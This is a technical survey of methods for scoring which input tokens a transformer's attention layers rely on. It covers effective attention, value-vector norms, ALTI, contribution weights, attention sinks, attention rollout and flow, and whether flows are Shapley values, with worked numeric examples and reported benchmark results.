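Brunner and colleagues used this sum to prove that a head's output need not determine its attention weights. Let the rows of a matrix T be one head's projected value vectors, one per source token, so that one token's attention weights a give the output aT. In BERT, these rows are projected from 64-dimensional value vectors, so at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. For a text of more than 64 tokens, some nonzero vector ã therefore satisfies ãT = 0, and adding ã to a leaves the output unchanged.

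The new weights must also be possible outputs of a softmax. They sum to one if the entries of ã sum to zero, which adds one more equation. They stay positive if ã is small enough, because the original softmax weights are all positive. With n tokens and d dimensions, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights, or 63 when n = 128 and d = 64.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three sources have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.15, and so do weights of 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01.

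Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They project the weights onto the space of lists that T maps to zero, subtract the result, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, effective attention is 0, 0.03 and 0.06, so the score of the source with a value of zero falls to zero. Effective attention can be negative and needn't sum to one.

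In BERT, raw attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, peaks in the middle layers. This peak disappears in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that effective attention is less associated with the separator on a set of language-understanding tasks.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, wanted scores that still form a probability distribution. They subtract only lists whose entries sum to zero, so the total stays at one. They also offer a proof that the scores are never negative, but the example with three sources contradicts it, because their method gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. The source that adds nothing still gets the largest score.

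In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the original proof leaves out how a head produces its weights. The softmax scores are products of queries and keys, and the dimension of the keys limits which sets of scores are possible. The head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights on similar grounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof implies, though still not always unique.

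As in the LSTM classifiers, weights that aren't unique can still affect influence. In the example, setting the third source's value to zero lowers the output by 0.10 under the first set of weights but by only 0.02 under the second. A weakness of effective attention is that it normally equals raw attention in texts of up to 64 tokens, so a source with a tiny value vector keeps its full weight in those texts.

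### The length of what a source adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simpler correction that scores each source by the length (Euclidean norm) of its weighted vector, ‖a ṽ‖. Unlike effective attention, this score works the same way for texts of any size and falls in proportion to the vector's length.

They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For ordinary words, the weight and the length of the projected value vector were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token the correlation was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the attention on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between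 rarity and length), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words through their value vectors, which a map of attention weights wouldn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to recover word alignments from a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with human alignments. When they aligned the word the decoder was reading, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two older statistical alignment tools had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. When they aligned the word the decoder was about to produce, the best-layer error rates rose to 47.7% with attention weights and 41.4% with lengths. Lengths gave lower error rates in both cases, but agreement with human alignments is only indirect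 evidence about what the model's output depended on.

For a layer with several heads, they add up a source's weighted vectors across the heads before measuring the length. The score therefore accounts for cancellation between heads but not between sources. In the two-source example, the lengths are 0.08 and 0.45, which add up to 0.53, but the output's length is only 0.38. The two lengths alone don't show that the first source's vector partly cancels the second's.

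### The residual connection and layer normalisation

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to BERT's whole attention block, LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The residual connection is easy to include because the attending token's previous vector x is added to what that token contributes to itself through attention.

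Layer normalisation subtracts the mean m of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, then multiplies by learned numbers γ and adds a learned vector β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can split the normalised sum y = Σ yⱼ into one term per source:

LayerNorm(y) = Σⱼ γ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) + β

The split is exact for the vector the model computed, but it does not exactly predict how that vector would change if a source were removed, because the removal would also change s(y) and therefore every other term.

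To summarise a layer, they divided the length of everything that came from other tokens by the sum of that length and the length of what came from the reader itself. They call this the mixing ratio. The averages depended greatly on which parts of the block they included:

| Included in the score | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
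| Attention weights, with half of each score assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual vector and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual vectors are much longer than the vectors attention adds to them, so each layer mixes tokens far less than one would infer from its attention weights. This fits with Brunner and colleagues' finding that BERT's vectors keep much of their original token, especially in the early layers. It may also explain why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns without harming a model's performance. The common shortcut of attributing half of a layer's output to the residual connection overstates the mixing in BERT-base more than twofold. No other fixed share would fit well, because the mixing ratio of individual tokens ranged from 1.3% to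 61.3%.

### Distances and the second normalisation

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons why length is a poor measure of a source's part in the output. It ignores direction. It also squares every entry, so a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate the result. Their method, ALTI, starts from the same split of the attention block but measures how close each source's term Tⱼ comes to the block's output y. It uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

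c(j) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tₖ‖₁)

Dividing by the total makes the scores for each output position sum to one. In the two-source example, without a residual connection or normalisation, ‖y‖₁ is 0.52 and the distances are 0.60 and 0.08. Subtracting each distance from ‖y‖₁ gives −0.08 for the first source and 0.44 for the second. Clipping raises the negative value to 0, so the final scores are 0 and 1.

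Clipping at zero keeps the shares non-negative, but it gives a source that works against the output the same score as one that adds nothing. It can also give a score of zero to a source that contributes strongly in the output's direction. If one source adds (3, 0) and another adds (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0). The two terms are at distances 2 and 3 from the output, while the output is at distance 1 from zero, so both clipped scores are zero and the shares are undefined.

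*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) still uses Euclidean lengths but measures them at the end of the layer. It includes the residual connection and layer normalisation of BERT's feed-forward block, but omits the direct effect of the feed-forward computation because it is nonlinear and doesn't split into one term per source. Its definition doesn't divide the lengths by their total.

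Modarressi and colleagues multiplied the layers' scores together and compared the results with a gradient-based ranking on short film reviews. The average rank correlation with the gradients was −0.11 for attention weights, 0.44 for vector lengths, and 0.73 for vector lengths with the residual connection. Adding the first layer normalisation lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The two normalisations partly cancel out because the second tends to have opposite learned weights in dimensions where the first has unusually large ones. An exact measure of half a layer can therefore match the gradients less well than an approximate measure of the whole layer.

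These correlations measure agreement with gradients rather than influence. Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods more directly by deleting words from the input. They used comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. Here are their results for BERT (integrated gradients is the method that adds up gradients along a path):

| Method | Short film reviews: comprehensiveness | Short film reviews: sufficiency | IMDb: comprehensiveness | IMDb: sufficiency |
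|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

GlobEnc did much better than rollout but worse than integrated gradients, despite its high correlation with another gradient method. ALTI and GlobEnc both multiply the layers' scores together, so the gap between them comes from how they score each layer. ALTI did best although it includes only the first normalisation. The collapse that Modarressi and colleagues saw therefore probably came from measuring Euclidean length when there are outlier dimensions, and not simply from stopping halfway through the layer.

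Models that normalise before the heads, such as Llama, add the attention output to the residual vector without normalising the sum, so the first step does not require splitting the normalisation.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector goes in the direction of the layer's attention output. They take the dot product of the two and divide by the output's squared length:

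cₕ(i,j) = ⟨o(i), aₕ(i,j) ṽₕ(j)⟩ / ‖o(i)‖² = aₕ(i,j) × ‖ṽₕ(j)‖/‖o(i)‖ × cos(o(i), ṽₕ(j))

The second form splits the contribution into the attention weight, the relative norm (the length of the projected value vector relative to that of the output vector) and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

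In the two-source example, the squared length of the output is 0.32² + 0.2² = 0.1424. The first source's dot product is 0.32 × (−0.08) = −0.0256, which gives a contribution of −0.18. The second source's is 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.168, which gives 1.18. Split into factors, the first contribution is 0.8 × 0.265 × (−0.848) and the second is 0.2 × 5.93 × 0.995. The methods therefore score the same two sources quite differently:

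| Score | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Length of weighted vector | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| The same, as a share of the total | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| ALTI, without residual or normalisation | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution weight | −0.18 | 1.18 |

Contributions sum to one because the weighted vectors sum to the output. In a layer with several heads, the sum is over all heads and sources, so a head with little effect on the layer's output has a small share of the total. Attention weights instead sum to one within each head, no matter how short that head's output vector is.

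In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first. The product of weight and relative norm accounted for 58%, and the product of weight and cosine for 83%. Direction thus matters more than length for these tokens. But these figures only relate contributions to the factors used to calculate them, so they aren't evidence that contributions predict influence.

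Contribution weights can also miss a source's influence. If one source adds (0, 3) and another adds (2, −3), the output is (2, 0) and the contributions are 0 and 1, yet removing the first source would change the output to (2, −3). Measuring by vector length would give the two sources 3 and about 3.6, so the first would not be missed. The formula also covers only the attention output, not the residual connection or the feed-forward block, so contributions sum to one even in a layer whose attention barely changes the attending token's vector.

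### Attention sinks

In many decoders, the first token of a text behaves much like the first source in the example. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They were trying to run models on very long texts by storing the keys and values of only the latest tokens. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

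Their explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because, under a causal mask, every later token can attend to it. When they trained a small model with a dedicated learned token at the start of every text, that token alone was enough to serve as the sink.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace attention sinks further back, to the variance of the first token's vector. The first token has no earlier tokens to average with, so its vector has a different variance from the others, and a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks then amplify the difference. The researchers created sinks at other positions by changing the attention mask or by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector.

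Sinks also occur outside decoders and at tokens other than the first. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists them in BERT, mixture-of-experts models and image models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that appear in the middle layers of some models. A method that ignores only the first token would miss these.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the first token's value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. These vectors were typically 5% to 30% as long as other tokens' vectors in the same head, and pointed slightly away from them, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. Weighting attention by length therefore sharply lowers the first token's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's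 average share was 70.8% using attention alone, 15.9% using lengths and 14.2% using contributions. They give the same three figures for a 3B model, so one set may be a copying error. In a 1B model, however, the share was higher using contributions (24.3%) than using lengths (14.7%).

Multiplying weight by length doesn't always remove the sink from the top of the ranking, either. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token was still the one most often ranked first in about 51% of the heads of Gemma 7B and 60% of those of Llama 3.2 1B.

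Researchers disagree about what sinks do. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), some work treats them as a way for a head to do nothing, while other work finds structured, global information in them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that sinks suppress other content. Many irrelevant tokens with small weights can together contribute a noticeable vector, and the sink's opposing vector cancels some of it.

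The two-source example shows how this could work. If the first source took all the attention, the output would have a length of 0.10. The output is shortest, at about 0.04, when the first source has 96% of the attention and the second source's contribution almost cancels the first's. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a minimum below 100% attention in real heads. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, perplexity rose steadily. These short vectors therefore matter to the model, but the rise doesn't prove that suppression is the reason, because later layers might have come to rely on a constant vector from the first token.

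A sink also affects the output by taking attention that would otherwise go to other tokens, an effect that none of these scores measures. In the example, setting the first source's value vector to zero changes the output from (0.32, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). Hiding that source from the reader instead gives the second source all the attention, and the output becomes (2, 1), almost six times as long as the original. The first source's contribution of −0.18 describes the effect of zeroing its value vector but greatly understates the effect of hiding it.

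### Removing value vectors in larger models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. In each head, they averaged each source's score over its own position and all later readers. They then set the projected value vectors with the highest scores in every layer to zero and measured the change in perplexity. In a second test, they did the same with the lowest scores. If the scores are good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

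On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the absolute value of the contribution did best in both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by length helped. Also dividing by the length of the layer's output added little, as expected, since this only changes how much each reader counts in the average. Including the cosine brought the largest improvement. The ranking was similar on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, except that DeepSeek 7B partly departed from it in the test that removed the highest-scoring vectors.

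They also removed low-scoring vectors from Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions from benchmarks including MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They could remove more vectors before accuracy fell when they used contributions than when they used the other three scores.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from their main tests, identifying them by a cosine above 0.95 with the token that marks the start of the text. When sinks were included, in a test reported in the appendix, removing the vectors with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contributions damaged them more gradually. They see this as attention weights wrongly ranking sinks as the most critical tokens. But in the first test, the best score was the one whose top choices did the most damage when removed,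 and by that rule attention weights did well here. Excluding sinks makes sense for finding out which content matters, but the results then don't cover influence in general.

Protecting sinks also affected the test of low-scoring vectors. Qwen3 8B has several sinks, and most scoring methods gave some of them low scores. Removing these sinks hurt the model early in the test, so a low score did not guarantee that a vector was safe to remove. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked the vectors of all layers together instead of layer by layer. The results became less stable for Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, and the advantage of contributions shrank.

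The experiments are good evidence that accounting for direction improves on weights and lengths within a layer. They don't establish that contributions are better than ALTI or gradients, since neither was among the four scores tested. The intervention also suits the formula, because it zeroes the vectors that the formula measures and leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged. Deleting a word from the prompt would change the weights as well. Since each head can lose a different set of tokens, the tests don't directly check any ranking of the words in a prompt.

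## Combining layers with attention rollout and attention flow

The scores in the previous section describe one layer, but a model's output depends on all of its layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention from an output position back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the results. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could pass from a token to the output. Both methods use the same graph and need only the attention weights from one run of the model.

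### The layered attention graph

The graph has one node for each token at each level, starting with the input tokens and continuing with the tokens' vectors after every layer. An edge runs from each source at one level to each reader at the next. Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights of a layer's heads, which gives one matrix W per layer with one row per reader. To include the residual connection, they model the layer as

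V(l+1) = V(l) + W V(l) = (W + I) V(l)

where V(l) holds the tokens' vectors after layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of W + I sums to two, so they divide by two:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The attention share is therefore 0.5, a number that comes from making the rows sum to one rather than from a measurement. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is far too high for BERT-base, and changing the share can change the ranking of tokens.

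In the three-token example, the last token's last-layer row is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Halving it gives (0.05, 0.35, 0.1), and adding 0.5 for the token itself gives (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). The same steps turn the two layers into these matrices:

| Reader | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

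### Attention rollout

Rollout reads an edge weight as the proportion of the reader's information that came from the source. If a reader takes 0.35 of its information from a position that took 0.25 of its own from token 1, then 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 reached the reader from token 1 along that path. Other paths lead through other positions, and rollout adds them all up. With two layers, the score of input token s for output position t is

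R(t,s) = Σₘ A₂(t,m) A₁(m,s)

where m runs over the positions in between. This sum is the definition of a matrix product, so R = A₂A₁. With L layers, the product A_L ⋯ A₂A₁ likewise contains, for each pair of input and output, the sum over all paths of the products of their weights. The rows of every matrix sum to one, and therefore so do the rows of the product.

For the last position in the example, the scores are:

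- Token 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.05 + 0.0875 + 0.06 = 0.1975
- Token 2: 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2625 + 0.18 = 0.4425
- Token 3: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Tokens 1 and 3 both get more weight than they do in the last layer's raw attention. Token 1 gets more because the vector at position 2 already contained some of its information, and token 3 gets more because the residual connection carries its information forward at the same position.

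In a 12-layer model without a causal mask, a text of 100 tokens has 10²² paths between any input token and any output position. The matrix product sums over these paths without listing them. To score one output position, the algorithm takes that position's row in the last layer's matrix, multiplies it by the matrix of the layer below, and repeats this down to the input. The amount of computation grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens.

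Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version for a single head. It multiplies that head's matrix by the rollout of the layers below, in which the heads are still combined. Following one head number through all the layers would make no sense, because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before passing them to the next.

### Attention flow

Attention flow turns the same graph into a flow network. Each edge e has a capacity c(e), equal to its weight in A. A flow assigns each edge an amount f(e) and must meet two conditions:

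0 ≤ f(e) ≤ c(e) for every edge

inflow = outflow for every node between the input token and the output

The score of an input token is the largest total flow that can travel from it to the output position. The classic algorithm for finding this maximum, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, starts with no flow. It finds a path with spare capacity on every edge, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats until no such path remains. It can also reduce the flow on an edge if rerouting it would increase the total.

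With only two layers, the paths from one input token to one output never share an edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of the paths' smallest capacities:

- Token 1: min(1, 0.05) + min(0.25, 0.35) + min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.40
- Token 2: min(0.75, 0.35) + min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65
- Token 3: min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.60

In deeper models the paths overlap, so this shortcut fails. If two paths could each carry 0.5 but both end in the same edge with a capacity of 0.6, the maximum flow is 0.6, not 1.

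| Score for the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw last layer | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.1975 | 0.4425 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.65 |

All three methods rank the tokens in the same order here, but the top score is seven times the bottom one in the raw weights, 2.2 times in rollout and 1.6 times in flow. In Abnar and Zuidema's models, too, flow spread the scores over a set of well-attended tokens, while rollout was more focused. The flow scores sum to more than one because each token's flow is computed separately, with the network's full capacity available.

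Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema say its computation grows with the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is roughly the square of the number of edges. A 12-layer model reading 512 tokens has about 3 million edges, and the square of that is about 10¹³. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) lists newer algorithms, including one from 2023 whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges, but uses an older one. On a ten-word sentence, its version of flow took 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients.

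The gap in running time widens on longer texts. On prompts built from Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues computed rollout in 0.1 milliseconds per prompt and flow in about 73 seconds. Replacing each token in turn and rerunning the model took 4.4 seconds per prompt for a Qwen3 model and 11.4 for a Llama model, on a graphics processor. With their solver, flow took longer than the token-replacement experiment it is supposed to approximate.

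### What the graph leaves out

There is a model for which rollout would be exactly right. Suppose that each layer really computed (W + I)V, with nothing else in it. After two layers the vectors would be

V(2) = (W₂ + I)(W₁ + I) V(0) = 4 A₂A₁ V(0)

so the rollout scores would be the exact proportions in which the input vectors appear in the output vector. A real transformer differs from this model in several ways.

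A transformer doesn't mix its inputs linearly, because replacing a word also changes the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalisation. Jin and colleagues note that a word's influence would equal its rollout score if the attention weights stayed fixed.

The graph also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the value vectors, though GlobEnc and ALTI take the vectors into account.

Averaging treats all heads as equally important. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this seems to matter. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" a 0.8% probability of being positive. Adding a smiley raised this to 58.5%, but attention flow gave the smiley a low score and ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens. Computed for single heads, the flow to the smiley was 1.0 in some of them. If one of 12 heads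 puts all its attention on a token and the others ignore it, the average weight is about 0.08.

Finally, the graph doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain. The scores for the last position are the same whether one asks why the model predicted "positive" or why it didn't predict "negative". Two words that support opposite classes get equal scores if their paths have equal weights.

Attention flow shares all of these omissions, except that it treats attention weights as edge capacities instead of assuming linear mixing. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making many simplifying assumptions and suggested that later work could build the graph from effective attention or adjust the weights with gradients.

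### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In this task, it is clear which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with the singular "key", not the plural "cabinets". The model had six layers with eight heads each and no causal mask. It predicted the verb's number from a classification token, with 96% accuracy.

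As a measure of influence they used blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated Spearman's ρ between these changes and the attention scores of the classification token, and averaged it over 2,000 test sentences:

| Score, up to and including layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
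| Raw attention in that layer alone | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, rollout and flow did far better than raw attention. They also agreed more closely with gradients, at 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46 for raw attention. The results varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations in the blank-out test of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

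The raw weights of the first layer, where each source still represents a single input token, did almost as well as either method, with a correlation of 0.69. The experiment therefore shows that combining layers is better than using only the last layer, but it gives little evidence that combining them is better than using only the first.

In the first column, the correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.32, although first-layer rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity. For the classification token's row, this halves all the weights and then adds 0.5 to the token's own. The other tokens keep their order, so the drop must come from the classification token alone moving up the ranking. The sentences in this test are short, so one misplaced token can greatly lower the rank correlation.

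Abnar and Zuidema also tested the scores on DistilBERT, trained to classify film-review sentences from SST-2, but compared them only with gradients, on 100 sentences. In the final layer, the average correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation was about 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and the small advantage of rollout and flow could easily be noise. Both methods had done well on a small model with one well-defined task, but their scores correlated only weakly with gradients on this pretrained model.

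### Later tests

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the methods on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better. Their version of flow computes one flow for all the tokens, and its definition doesn't add the identity matrix.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
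|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow (joint version) | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDb. Flow did better than raw attention on the other four datasets, but integrated gradients did better than flow on all five.

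Results for rollout on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, are mixed. In *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), rollout came last of four methods in a test that removed patches in order of the scores each method gave them. On ImageNet it scored 0.2685, while the other three scored between 0.3404 and 0.3824. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports better results for rollout. In its deletion test, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.221 and a random order scored 0.480. On another dataset, MVTec, rollout still did better than final-layer attention, but RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, beat both.

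Most of the evidence from recent decoders is unfavorable to both methods. Jin and colleagues measured how well each score predicted the effect of replacing a token in the Wikipedia prompts. The correlation was 0.29 for rollout and 0.12 for flow, while the effects of two random replacements of the same token correlated at 0.65. The methods do poorly partly because the causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the output.

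In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether one model's internals can explain another model's behaviour. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and measured how each deletion changed the model's preference between the two answers. Among five open Llama and Qwen models, one model's rollout scores accounted for a median of 86% of the variation in another's, but for only 0.3% of the variation in the effects of the deletions.

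This comparison disadvantages rollout more than it appears to. Effects can be negative but rollout scores can't, so a sentence that strongly opposes the answer counts against rollout even if rollout ranks it first. The scores and the effects also came from different models. However, the effects in one open model accounted for a median of 40% of the variation in the effects in another, so differences between the models can't explain a figure as low as 0.3%.

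Chlenski and colleagues also found that two simpler ways of combining the same attention weights, taking their mean and taking their maximum, gave fairly similar scores, while rollout shared at most 5.4% of its variation with either. An explanation that mentions "attention" without specifying how the layers were combined could therefore refer to nearly unrelated rankings.

### Flow networks for decoders and translation models

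Abnar and Zuidema defined attention flow only informally and tested it only on encoders. Metzger and colleagues wrote out the flow networks for the other kinds of transformer.

In a decoder, an edge can run only from a position to itself or to a later one. The flow ends at the last position's final vector, because the model predicts the next token from that vector. Each generated token extends the network, so the flows must be recomputed at every step. Metzger and colleagues followed GPT-2 as it continued "My name is John, my profession is". Computing the flows took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per step, and the flow shifted heavily towards "profession" when the model was about to produce "doctor". To offset the effect of the causal mask, they also divided each flow by a number that depends on the token's position.

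Translation models often have an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In every decoder layer, each token attends to earlier tokens of the translation and to the encoder's final vectors. Information from the original sentence can therefore enter the decoder at any layer, and each decoder token has two rows of attention weights in each layer, each summing to one.

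For long texts, Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers, or by joining tokens such as "predict" and "ed" into one node. This saves time but isn't guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

They tried the combined network on a model that finds values making a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. The flow from the tokens in brackets was much lower than the flow from b, including when the two parts swapped places. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show which tokens the model relied on, because logic only determines which ones should matter.

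### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Deleting one token at a time can give a score of zero to two tokens that carry the same clue, because either is enough without the other. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every subset. The tokens are players, and a payoff function v assigns a number v(S) to each set S of players. Suppose the players join one at a time. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, over all n! possible orders:

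φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P_R(i) ∪ {i}) − v(P_R(i))]

Here P_R(i) is the set of players who come before i in order R. The values add up to the total payoff. Players who never change the payoff get zero, and players who always make the same difference get the same value.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claimed that attention flow has these properties when all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once, with all tokens sending flow together, and score each token by its outflow. They argue that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Each token would then add the same amount to the total flow regardless of which other tokens were included, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

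Metzger and colleagues gave a counterexample. Two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to a third node, whose only outgoing edge also has a capacity of 0.5. Either token can fill that outgoing edge alone, so the first to join adds 0.5 to the payoff and the other adds nothing. Each token's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, but a single maximum flow may give one token 0.5 and the other zero, even though their positions are identical.

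The three-token example has the same problem. The edges into the last position have capacities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, so the joint flow can't exceed 1. Sending 0.40 from token 1, 0.40 from token 2 and 0.20 from token 3 reaches this maximum, but so does sending 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 respectively. Token 3 ranks last in the first flow and first in the second.

For the true Shapley values, one has to recompute the maximum flow for every set of tokens:

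| Tokens allowed to send flow | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.95 |
| All three | 1.00 |

Token 1 joins first in two of the six orders and adds 0.40 each time. It adds 0.15 when it joins after token 2 alone, 0.30 after token 3 alone, and 0.05 in each of the two orders where it joins last. Its Shapley value is (2 × 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.225. The same calculation gives 0.375 for token 2 and 0.40 for token 3. Ordinary attention flow ranks token 2 first, with 0.65 against 0.60 for token 3, so its scores differ from this game's Shapley values even in ranking.

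Azarkhalili and Libbrecht objected on the grounds that maximum flows aren't unique. They built the same network twice, once with all its edges reversed, and the solver returned different flows in every combination of text length and depth that they tried. (The *size* of a maximum flow is always unique, so this problem doesn't affect the original method, which only uses the size of each token's separate flow.) To single out one solution, they add a penalty for each edge, with capacity u and flow f:

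−μ [log f + log(u − f)]

The penalty grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, and makes the best flow unique. If the payoff of a set of tokens is defined as the sum of their outflows in this flow, the outflows are provably Shapley values.

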